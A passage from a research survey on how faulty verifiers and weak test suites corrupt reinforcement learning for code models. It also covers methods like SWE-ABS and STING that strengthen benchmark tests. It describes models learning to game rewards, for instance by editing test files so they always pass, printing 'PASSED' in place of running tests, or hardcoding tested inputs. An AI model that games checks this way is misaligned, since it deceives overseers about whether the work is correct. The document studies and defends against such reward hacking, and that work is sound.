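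A model can gradually stop using a phrase that always earns the reward, probably because correct answers earn the same reward without it. If those answers become common quickly enough, the phrase no longer gives any advantage.

A trigger that never appears cannot spread. When the researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", and training went as well as with an exact checker. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the same limit in a simple simulated policy trained with GRPO. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with the reward and rarer if they correlated negatively, but a trait absent from every answer could not change.

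### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, so the checker accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers at the start. It rejected no correct answers, so its Youden's index was about 0.85. By that measure, it was much better than the checker that accepted half of wrong answers at random. Yet OLMo scored 87.4% after training with the random checker and about 2% after training with this one.

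The near-miss experiments give a cleaner comparison. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by having the checker accept them on only one side of the right answer. This checker made strictly fewer errors than the original, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward probably trained the policies to overshoot or undershoot consistently, whereas errors on the two sides had roughly balanced under the original checker.

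The effect also depends on the starting model. Accepting near misses caused only a plateau in the two main models, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed at every tolerance tried except the tightest, 0.01%. Faults can also interact in ways that measuring each one separately would not predict. Rejecting English answers only delayed OLMo's learning, and accepting "Certainly" only made it plateau, but when the two rules applied together, with rejection taking priority, OLMo collapsed completely.

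### When the trigger pays only some of the time

The planted errors above always earn the reward. Egashira and colleagues also ran versions in which the trigger earned it only 80% or 50% of the time. For near misses and "Certainly", true scores improved as this rate fell. For "python", the 80% version delayed learning substantially without causing a full collapse. Qwen's score fell at first, began to recover after about 100 updates, and ended below the clean level. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with an exact checker.

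The difference in how often each strategy is rewarded may explain this. At the start, an honest attempt succeeds about 20% of the time, so using a trigger that is rewarded 80% of the time works much better. But if the policy keeps improving at arithmetic, honest attempts eventually succeed more than 80% of the time and become the better strategy. They exceed the success rate of a trigger that is rewarded 50% of the time much sooner. If the trigger is always rewarded, honest attempts can at most match it.

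Repeated errors are most dangerous when they occur every time, and a deterministic test suite always gives the same program the same result. Occasional exact checking can offset this in some cases. With an exact checker on every tenth update, the runs that had levelled off mostly recovered. Their policies usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The collapsing runs needed the exact checker on every second update, which would be a heavy burden where exact checking takes a lot of resources.

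### Correct and wrong programs that earn the same reward

The same reasoning applies to a single programming task. Suppose that 20% of the policy's programs are correct, 30% are wrong but accepted, and 50% are wrong and rejected. Half the programs pass, so every passing program gets an advantage of +1 and every failing one gets −1. Training removes the rejected programs, but the reward does not distinguish the correct programs from the wrong ones that pass.

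If correct programs and wrong programs that pass the tests keep their ratio of two to three, the policy ends up with 40% correct programs and 60% wrong ones. Every program then passes, so learning stops. True success has doubled but can't rise further. Under the theory of random noise, however, wrong programs should eventually disappear, because Youden's index is 0.625. This follows from a false-positive rate of 37.5%, since the tests accept 30 of every 80 wrong programs.

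But the ratio may not hold. Rad and colleagues prove that when a task has several correct approaches, training in their model of GRPO ends with only the one that was most common at the start. A more common approach appears more often in each group, so it receives more reinforcement. In a group of ten programs drawn from the example, the wrong approach would get three positive updates and the correct one two. The wrong approach would then make up a larger share of the next group, and its lead would grow.

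Rad and colleagues prove this for competition between correct approaches. Extending the result to wrong approaches is a natural inference because their equations depend only on the rewards. A wrong program that always passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so the two compete on equal terms. Their analysis doesn't cover this case because it gives all wrong approaches the same random chance of passing.

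Solving their equations for the example gives the following course of training. The unit of time is the interval between the first two rows.

| Training time | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 28% | 54% | 18% | 75% |
| 2.6 | 25% | 71% | 4% | 94% |
| 6 | 16% | 83% | 1% | 99% |
| 14 | 8% | 92% | under 1% | nearly 100% |

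The pass rate rises throughout training, from 50% to nearly 100%, while true success rises to about 28% and then declines towards zero. The gain comes early and the decline is slow, so a short training run might end while the policy is still better than it was at the start.

This result assumes, among other things, that the correct programs all share one approach and the accepted wrong programs all share another. If the wrong 30% were instead split among six approaches at 5% each, the correct approach would be the most common, and training would favor it. The outcome depends on which single approach is most common, so training can still favor the correct approach on a task where most passing programs are wrong.

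The calculation also assumes that the policy can adjust each approach separately and that updates take the plain form in Rad and colleagues' model. They note that with natural-gradient updates, accepted approaches would keep their original ratio, apart from random sampling variation. In the example, true success would then level off at around 40% instead of collapsing. Real language models use the same parameters for many programs, so reinforcing one approach can make others more or less likely, an effect the equations omit.

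Finally, one approach can take over only if the policy returns to the same problem many times. In Rad and colleagues' own experiment, each programming problem came up only twice. Competition between approaches to a single problem would barely have begun, so any larger effect would have to come from learning that carries over between problems.

### Gaps in one task and gaps in every task

The planted triggers were well suited to carrying over between questions, because "Certainly" earned the reward on all of them and a policy could learn to use it from any one. A policy may learn nothing it can reuse from a gap in one programming task's tests. In the SymPy example from the first section, the wrong patch passed because no test created a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation was off. A policy rewarded for skipping that safety check has learned little that will help it pass the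 next task, where the library and the gaps in the tests are different.

An error is task-specific if exploiting it helps only on the task where it occurs, and task-general if the same behaviour earns false rewards across many tasks. Both kinds are systematic, but they should affect training differently. When a policy sees each task only a few times, task-specific errors push it in many unrelated directions and may partly cancel out, as random noise does.

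One experiment by Egashira and colleagues supports the view that a consistent checker error does lasting harm only if the policy can learn to trigger it. The checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. This rule was consistent, but the models had difficulty targeting that range. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and learning was only delayed. The runs that looked more like a plateau mostly had wider ranges, which are easier to hit.

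The most dangerous weaknesses in real test suites would be those that many tasks share. Some plausible examples are:

- a test script that the program can edit or stop early
- hidden tests that reuse the worked examples in the task description, which rewards copying out the expected answers
- numerical comparisons with a loose tolerance, which closely resemble the planted near misses
- test suites written by one automatic method that always leaves out the same things, such as very large inputs or error handling
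- a rule that runs only some of a repository's test files, so that breaking other features costs nothing

Conditional advantage suggests that these two kinds of false positive would affect training differently. Rewarding programs that neglect error handling would probably lead to a plateau, because those programs can still be right about everything else. Rewarding programs that stop the test run early would be more likely to cause a collapse, because they do this instead of solving the task.

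Most weaknesses, however, would affect only some tasks, so they are more like the triggers that produced a reward 80% or 50% of the time. If exploiting a weakness works on a third of tasks, a policy that can solve most of them honestly would earn less by relying on the exploit. But if the tasks are so hard that honest attempts rarely succeed, the exploit would be the policy's best source of reward. Harder collections of tasks may therefore be more vulnerable even if their tests are no weaker.

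In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a weakness that was present in every task and seems closer to those in real software. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It could edit both the solution file and the test file, so it could earn the reward by making the test always pass or by changing the target. The researchers measured true success by separately checking solutions against the original puzzle.

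Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though cheating would have been rewarded every time. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the resistant models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. All of these solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% were cheats because the test could not detect cheating. Several models then began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. As cheating spread, the true success rate stalled or fell.

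These results match the role of starting frequency in the arithmetic experiments. A weakness that earns reward on every task may do no harm if the policy never tries to exploit it, but a few examples can be enough to make the policy start. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming exercises, where models copied expected values from the visible tests into their code, so they had learned more than how to edit one file.

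Task-specific gaps could add up if a policy learns to work out what the tests are likely to check and writes only enough code to pass, because that strategy can exploit two test suites whose gaps have nothing in common. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, argues that more varied training favours such general strategies over tricks that work on one kind of task. In the model, reasoning about how to earn reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. If real training behaves the same way, adding more varied tasks would make any single gap matter less but strengthen the general habit of writing code for the tests.

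## The view that tests can be strengthened as models improve

In the arithmetic experiments, a policy could rely on a false positive for hundreds of updates because nobody repaired the faulty checker. Developers of real training tasks can repair their checkers. If they do so about as fast as the policy finds new wrong programs that pass, false positives would interrupt learning but not limit how much the policy eventually learns.

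The Qwen Team makes the general case for this approach in *The Verification Horizon*. Nobody can directly measure what a user wants from a program, so every verifier checks a proxy for it. The proxy is incomplete because people often can't say everything they expect until they see a faulty program. Training then widens the gap, because a policy rewarded for satisfying the proxy also learns to exploit the places where it differs from what the user wanted.

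The team judges verifiers by whether they are efficient enough to run at the scale of training, faithful to what the user wants, and robust, meaning that their verdicts stay accurate while an improving policy optimises against them. In the team's view, each common kind of verifier lacks one of these qualities.

| Verifier | Cheap at scale | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
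| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger policy can exploit it |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The team therefore expects every fixed reward to fail eventually. After each stretch of training, it updated its cheating monitor to catch newly discovered tricks.

That expectation goes further than the evidence supports. The exact checker in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments was also a fixed reward, yet it left the models nothing to exploit. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem rules out a universal checker, but not an adequate test suite for one function. The argument is most convincing for tasks whose full requirements nobody has written down, such as many GitHub issues.

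### Looking for disagreement with the gold patch

One way to find a gap is to write more tests and see whether a patch that passed the old ones now behaves differently from the gold patch. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had already screened for fairness. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository, and picks three files where new tests probably belong.
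2. It narrows the choice to particular functions or classes, and then to particular lines.
3. It writes new tests for that spot, sampling 61 times per task, mostly at settings that make its output more varied.
4. UTBoost runs the new tests on the gold patch and on each agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

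In one example, the task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two then differed in length. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had missing values.

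UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to the 26 tasks, not to the whole benchmark. UTBoost also found that the benchmark's own software often parsed the test logs incorrectly, for instance by treating a comment as the name of a test. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches.

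Writing the tests cost about $1.60 per task, but the method cannot identify where a suite is weak. The model extends the existing tests and may repeat what they already cover. The method also reveals a gap only if some agent has submitted an incorrect patch that passes because of it.

### Writing tests against plausible wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, creates the wrong patches itself and strengthens each suite in two stages.

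The coverage stage deals with code that no test runs. A model reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests. It then reviews them and loosens any that depend on details specific to the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and a coverage tool identifies which of those lines the tests never run. The model then writes more tests to cover them.

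Tests can run a line without checking its result, so the mutation stage looks for faults that the tests run but don't detect. A model writes "mutants", patches that are deliberately and subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three model votes then decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong mutant passes the current suite, the model writes a test to reject it. If a mutant that behaves like the gold patch fails, the suite is too strict, and the model loosens the test that rejected it.

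A task from Django, a web framework, shows why the mutation stage is needed. The issue asked for the code that starts the PostgreSQL database client to pass the password through an environment variable named PGPASSWORD. Environment variables must be text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first, while 25 of the agents' patches left out the conversion:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # as in the gold patch
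env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # as in the 25 patches
```

The original test uses only one password, "secret", which is already text, so both versions pass. Measuring coverage wouldn't reveal the gap, because the test already runs the relevant line. A mutant without the conversion would reveal it, since it passes the whole suite yet differs from the gold patch. The model writing the new test has two copies of the repository, and edits the test until it passes on the copy with the gold patch and fails on the copy with the mutant. The strengthened suite for this task uses passwords that aren't text, and all 25 patches fail it.

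Yu, Cao and colleagues ran their new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

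They also applied the method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with larger changes in several programming languages. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Harder tasks evidently do not have stronger tests, which matters because false positives make up a larger share of the passes on them.

On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. Much of the difference may come from the models and the information they were given, since SWE-ABS used the newer GPT-5 and showed it the gold patch. Its initial tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks, before any search for uncovered lines or use of mutants. The coverage stage raised this to 198 and the mutation stage to 251. Another possible reason is that UTBoost selected its tests for catching older agents' mistakes, and newer agents may make different ones. If so, tests written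 against one generation of models become less useful for the next, as the Qwen Team's argument implies.

### Altering the gold patch

The STING method also starts with deliberate faults, but first uses them to find where a test suite is weak. In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) created variants of each gold patch in two ways. A program applied 32 fixed kinds of edit, such as replacing a condition with "false" or changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". A language model, GPT-5-mini, wrote ten more variants per task that resembled plausible developer mistakes. STING then filtered out variants that only restated the gold patch and ran the original tests on the rest.

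At least one altered patch passed the tests in 385 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, or 77%. The language model wrote a passing patch for nearly all of these tasks, while the fixed edits produced one for only 50. The 77% measures how many test suites a faulty patch can pass, not how often agents go wrong, because the model was told to write faulty patches that would pass.

In a sample of 77 tasks, the researchers traced more than half of the gaps to tests that tried too few inputs. Other tests skipped a path that the patch changes or checked only the visible output. The sample also included the Django password task, but for a different reason. Its test covers only the case where PGPASSWORD is initially unset and the database program succeeds, so it misses variants that fail when the variable already exists or that skip the error check. A new test with a numeric password would not necessarily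 detect either fault, so a suite can remain weak after a successful repair.

For each survivor, the model compares the altered patch with the gold patch, looks for a case where they behave differently, and writes a test for it. In another Django task, the gold patch changes how one function encodes special characters and updates a second function that decodes them when it builds links. An agent's patch changed only the encoder, which was all the original test checked. STING's test sends text through both functions and checks the finished link, which the agent's patch gets wrong.

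STING kept 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. In another 174 tasks, an altered patch passed the existing tests but STING added no new ones. Some of those patches may have been correct, but the rest reveal gaps in the tests that STING did not close.

Several leading agents appear in both studies. The table shows how many percentage points each agent's score fell under the three sets of new tests.

| Agent | Original score | UTBoost | SWE-ABS | STING |
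|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 1.0 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 0.6 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 1.2 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 0.6 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 0.6 | 14.6 | 7.4 |

SWE-ABS lowers each score by about twice as much as STING does. It may catch more mistakes, since it used a larger model and covered more tasks, or it may reject more correct patches. Li and colleagues read 66 of the patches that STING rejected and judged them invalid, with one ambiguous case. Yu, Cao and colleagues had to correct many of their new tests by hand, as described below.

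### When the repair is faulty

Models often make mistakes when writing new tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write repair tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose existing tests seemed to accept a wrong patch. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch (the developers' own fix), 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it. Rajan examined six of the faulty tests and found ordinary errors, such as importing from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

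Some pipelines ask a model to judge whether a new test blocks a wrong patch instead of running the test. In Rajan's experiment this was unreliable. Three of the 11 tasks accepted only the gold patch, which left eight to repair. The judge reported that seven of the eight were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Over four versions of the experiment, 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch could be checked by running the code, and 31 were right. In 14 of the other cases the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the wrong one.

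The experiment is small, and Sonnet 4 was far from the strongest model by the time Rajan published the results. In some of the runs, a file mix-up also caused the model to write tests against the wrong versions of the faulty patches. The comparison of seven claimed repairs with one confirmed repair comes from a run without that problem.

Rajan later required every repair to be checked by running it, and the yield was much higher. The pipeline produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith, a collection that researchers had used to train a coding agent. The two yields aren't directly comparable, because SWE-smith's bugs are artificial and each of these fixes had already given a different answer from the gold patch on a known input, which probably makes a test much easier to write. But the result suggests that a pipeline can still repair test suites when many first drafts fail,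 if it discards bad tests automatically.

### What a new test must do

Rajan's rule for accepting a repair test has two parts:

- The gold patch must pass the test.
- The wrong patch must fail it.

Both checks only require running code. The following invented tests for the Django password task show what they catch.

| New test | Gold patch | Patch without the conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
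| The password "secret" arrives unchanged | Passes | Passes | Discard, because it blocks nothing |
| The number 1234 arrives as a number | Fails | Passes | Discard, because it demands the wrong behaviour |
| The number 1234 arrives as the text "1234" | Passes | Fails | Keep |
| The same, and the code must call `os.environ.copy()` | Passes | Fails | Keep, although it is too strict |

The last test meets both requirements but is still a bad test. The gold patch uses that call to copy the existing environment variables, but Python has other ways to copy them, and a correct patch that used one of those would fail. Neither check can detect this because neither runs the test on a correct alternative to the gold patch.

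When Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand, they found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the gold patch, even though their method was meant to loosen such tests. They corrected the tests and kept the tasks in their results. Without those tasks, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches instead of 2,184. They report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, which is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject.

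Li and colleagues added a third check for this reason. STING rewrites the gold patch without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming variables, swapping the sides of a comparison or turning one kind of loop into another, and drops any test that fails on a rewritten version. It also uses a model to screen out tests tied to the gold patch's implementation. Together these steps removed 23% of the candidate tests. However, the rewrites can only catch tests that depend on the form of the code. They can't catch a test that rejects a correct patch over behaviour the issue leaves open, such as the wording of an error message, because every rewritten version produces the same message as the gold patch.

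For such cases, someone has to decide what the issue requires. The password task is debatable, since the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. They treat converting the password to text as a requirement because the Python function that starts the database client accepts only text. Rajan found 169 patches in the SWE-smith data that differed from the gold patch on a case the issue describes, and a model reviewer judged 91 of them harmless. In 15 of those, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. A pipeline that treats every difference from the gold patch as an error would therefore reject many acceptable programs.

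### Tests that are already too strict

Original tests can have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on implementation details that the task description left open.
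- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

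OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 flawed tasks still make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and they remained after three engineers reviewed each candidate task in 2024 to remove such flaws.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

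Tests that are too strict probably do less lasting harm in training than tests that are too weak, as in the experiments on planted errors. But the pylint task is an extreme case, because a policy that doesn't guess the name can never earn the reward.

A test that no one could pass from the description alone can also reward a model for what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. During training, such a test would reinforce recalling the original fix over solving the problem.

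### What a full repair took

The most thorough repair so far is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which fixed 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and discarded 89. AI agents looked for faults by comparing each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. They also studied failed attempts by strong models to see whether the model or the task caused the failure, which turned up 39 tasks that the comparison had missed. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks that the agents had flagged.

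Under the engineers' rule, instructions must state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. To verify each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the edited text. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This step directly addresses the weakness of the two execution checks because it runs the tests on a correct program written independently of the gold patch.

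Most of this work made the benchmark fairer to correct patches and did little to strengthen the tests. Of the 391 repairs, 228 fixed the grading set-up or supplied a missing fact about the environment, and 119 mainly dealt with requirements that the instructions had left out. The team judged that only 34 tasks had insufficient tests. Because the engineers did not write new tests, the team discarded 33 of these and repaired one by adding a single check.

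The team also fixed a weakness that had affected every task. The old set-up ran the hidden tests in the same container the agent had used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and earn full marks without editing any source code. The new version copies only the agent's patch into a fresh container and runs the tests there. One change to the shared set-up was enough to fix this weakness, whereas gaps in individual test suites need separate work on each task.

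The 404 hours come to about two hours for each flagged task. At the same overall rate, a training collection of 10,000 tasks would need roughly 5,500 hours, or about three years of one engineer's time. Automatic methods are far cheaper. The figures for SWE-ABS imply a cost of about $2.50 per task, not counting the time people spent checking its tests. A training team can also drop doubtful tasks. To identify them, the Qwen Team built a model judge that explores the repository and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Against human labels, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 91 out of 100 for clarity but only 81 for the match between tests and instructions, even though the judge could consult the gold patch.

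### Whether repair keeps pace

Better models help repair tests. OpenAI says flaws in benchmarks are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because models can inspect tests, patches and failed attempts in much greater depth. The jump from UTBoost to SWE-ABS fits this claim, as do the 39 tasks that came to light only after strong agents had attempted them.

Researchers have also begun to use models to find and fix weaknesses in verifiers. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one model attacks a task's verifier, another fixes the weakness, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a method that repeats the attack after every accepted fix. Rajan reports that this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking a set of command-line tasks from 69.9%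 to 12.1%.

As models improve, they also get better at exploiting tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that features of a benchmark that were harmless when its designers built it can become exploitable later. In Rajan's audit, a newer attacking model found wrong patches that passed the same tests on more than twice as many tasks as the model it replaced.

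To check the repaired benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of its 642 remaining tasks by writing incorrect patches that would pass the tests. The model made one attempt at each task with the agent's normal view and one with the tests visible, and it succeeded on 23 tasks. One patch implemented a query rewriter as a table of the 16 tested queries, and another implemented a security option that rejected only the two arguments in the tests. The benchmark's own review had classed fewer than 5% of the original tasks as having insufficient tests, so reading the tests seems to have missed most of the gaps that an attack could find.

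Part of the reason may be that auditors tend to examine failures. When tests reject a correct patch, a strong model unexpectedly loses marks and someone investigates, whereas a wrong patch that passes looks like a success. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, and one of the two searches behind SWE-bench Pro V2 examined only failed runs. Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired problems in about 30% of the second version of their command-line tasks, but the repair fixed none of the four wrong passes that Rajan later found on the leaderboard.

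In training, tests only need to catch the wrong patches that the policy writes often enough to learn from, whereas under Rajan's attack they have to catch every wrong patch that a hostile model can devise. Developers can sample the policy's passing programs, compare them with the gold patch and write tests for the mistakes that recur. To do this, they have to audit successes as routinely as failures and have a trustworthy reference solution for every task. Yu, Cao and colleagues list the need for a gold patch as a limitation of their method, and that limitation will matter more if developers train on tasks that no one has solved before.

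## How often wrong programs pass in exercises and programming contests

False positives are easiest to measure on short exercises and contest problems. Each problem specifies the program's input and required output, so researchers can run the program on any legal input and compare its answer with a known correct solution's. Contest sites have also marked tens of millions of past submissions as right or wrong, using hidden tests written by experienced problem setters.

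### The first estimates

Most contest sites don't publish their full tests, so the makers of training collections have to write their own. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind checked how well such tests worked. For each collection, they picked 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem.

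| Collection | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but they are the share of passing programs that were wrong, so they partly reflect how weak the model was. The model had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, and many of its passes probably came on problems it could hardly solve. The samples are also small. The 60% for APPS is based on 50 programs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

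To strengthen CodeContests, the team altered existing inputs randomly, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping two characters. It kept a new input if 30 correct solutions all gave the same answer. It also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. The 4% comes from the validation problems, which had about 190 generated tests each. The training problems had only 79 on average, and the team did not filter them this way, so the 4% is weak evidence about rewards in training.

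### Enlarging an existing test suite

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average number of tests per HumanEval exercise from fewer than 10 to 764. Their tool, EvalPlus, works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 difficult new ones.
2. A program repeatedly alters these according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
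3. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on every input, and counts the program as wrong if any answer differs.

One exercise asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve the order. The program passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

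With the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. About 14% of the GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong, as were about 13% of ChatGPT's. DeepMind had found more than twice that share for its much weaker model. Liu and colleagues planned to extend the method to MBPP, and an enlarged version, MBPP+, followed.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues kept only enough tests to run the same parts of the code as the full set, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, so most of its wrong programs passed. When they chose tests that had caught other models' mistakes, about 14 tests per exercise lowered the score to 78.7%. Different models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so tests that catch one model's mistakes can also help in testing a model that is still being trained.

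### Wrong programs and slow programs

Contest problems have time limits, so a program that always gives the right answer can still fail. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the distances from every node in a tree to the root. A simple program walks each path separately. On a random tree the paths are short and it finishes quickly, but on a tree that forms one long chain, the work grows with the square of the number of nodes. Random tests would almost never include such a chain. In the paper's data, 30.0% of the incorrect programs written by models failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

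Their method, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, builds four kinds of input for the HardTests collection of 26,600 problems:

- small inputs that a language model writes directly
- random inputs from a generator program that the model writes
- for problems with answers such as "yes" or "no", inputs that lead to each answer
- "hacking" inputs, for which the model first imagines flawed or slow solutions and then writes generators for cases that would break them

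A validator program, also written by the model, discards inputs that violate the problem's rules. Up to eight human-written solutions then supply the expected answers, and the method accepts the answers if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. This costs about $0.23 per problem.

He and colleagues compared their tests with those of CodeContests and TACO, another large training collection, treating the contest sites' verdicts as correct. The table gives the share of passing programs that were wrong or too slow, for the easiest of seven difficulty levels and for the hardest four combined.

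| Programs written by | Difficulty | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Easiest | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hardest | 82% | 89% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | Easiest | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Hardest | 37% | 42% | 18% |
| People | Easiest | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| People | Hardest | 38% | 43% | 36% |

The share of passing programs that are wrong is much larger on hard problems, as the first section's arithmetic predicts. *Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, also counted about 4,000 TACO problems with five tests or fewer. The new tests helped much less with human-written programs, perhaps because fewer of them fail by being too slow.

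He et al. also state that 60% of programs passing the APPS tests are wrong, and that 46% of those passing the CodeContests tests are correct but too slow. Both numbers match DeepMind's table, so they appear to come from the same 50 programs per collection and should not count as a second measurement. In that table, though, the 46% includes the 4% that were wrong.

### Tests that correct programs fail

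Randomly altered inputs can also break a problem's rules. If the input must be a graph without cycles, altering one edge may create a cycle, and a correct program may then crash or never finish. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 67.1% of the generated tests in CodeContests met their problem's rules.

Two agents produce the replacement tests. One writes a program that generates inputs, including awkward cases. The other writes a validator that reports any input that breaks the problem's rules, so that the first can correct its generator. A third agent writes a checker for problems with several right answers.

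To evaluate the new tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues ran 1.72 million labelled submissions to 10,166 problems. For each problem, they calculated the true-positive rate (the share of correct programs that passed) and the true-negative rate (the share of wrong programs that failed). On more than 4,000 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. A policy could learn almost nothing from these problems, even if the tests seemed strict. The new tests nearly doubled the number of problems on which both rates were high.

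### Writing tests against accepted wrong programs

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, collected about 6,000 submissions that passed the tests in CodeContests+ despite being officially labeled "incorrect". An agent reads each program, guesses where it might fail and runs small experiments to check. It then writes code to generate an input that should make the program fail. The attack counts only if the input is legal, a standard solution handles it correctly and the target program fails.

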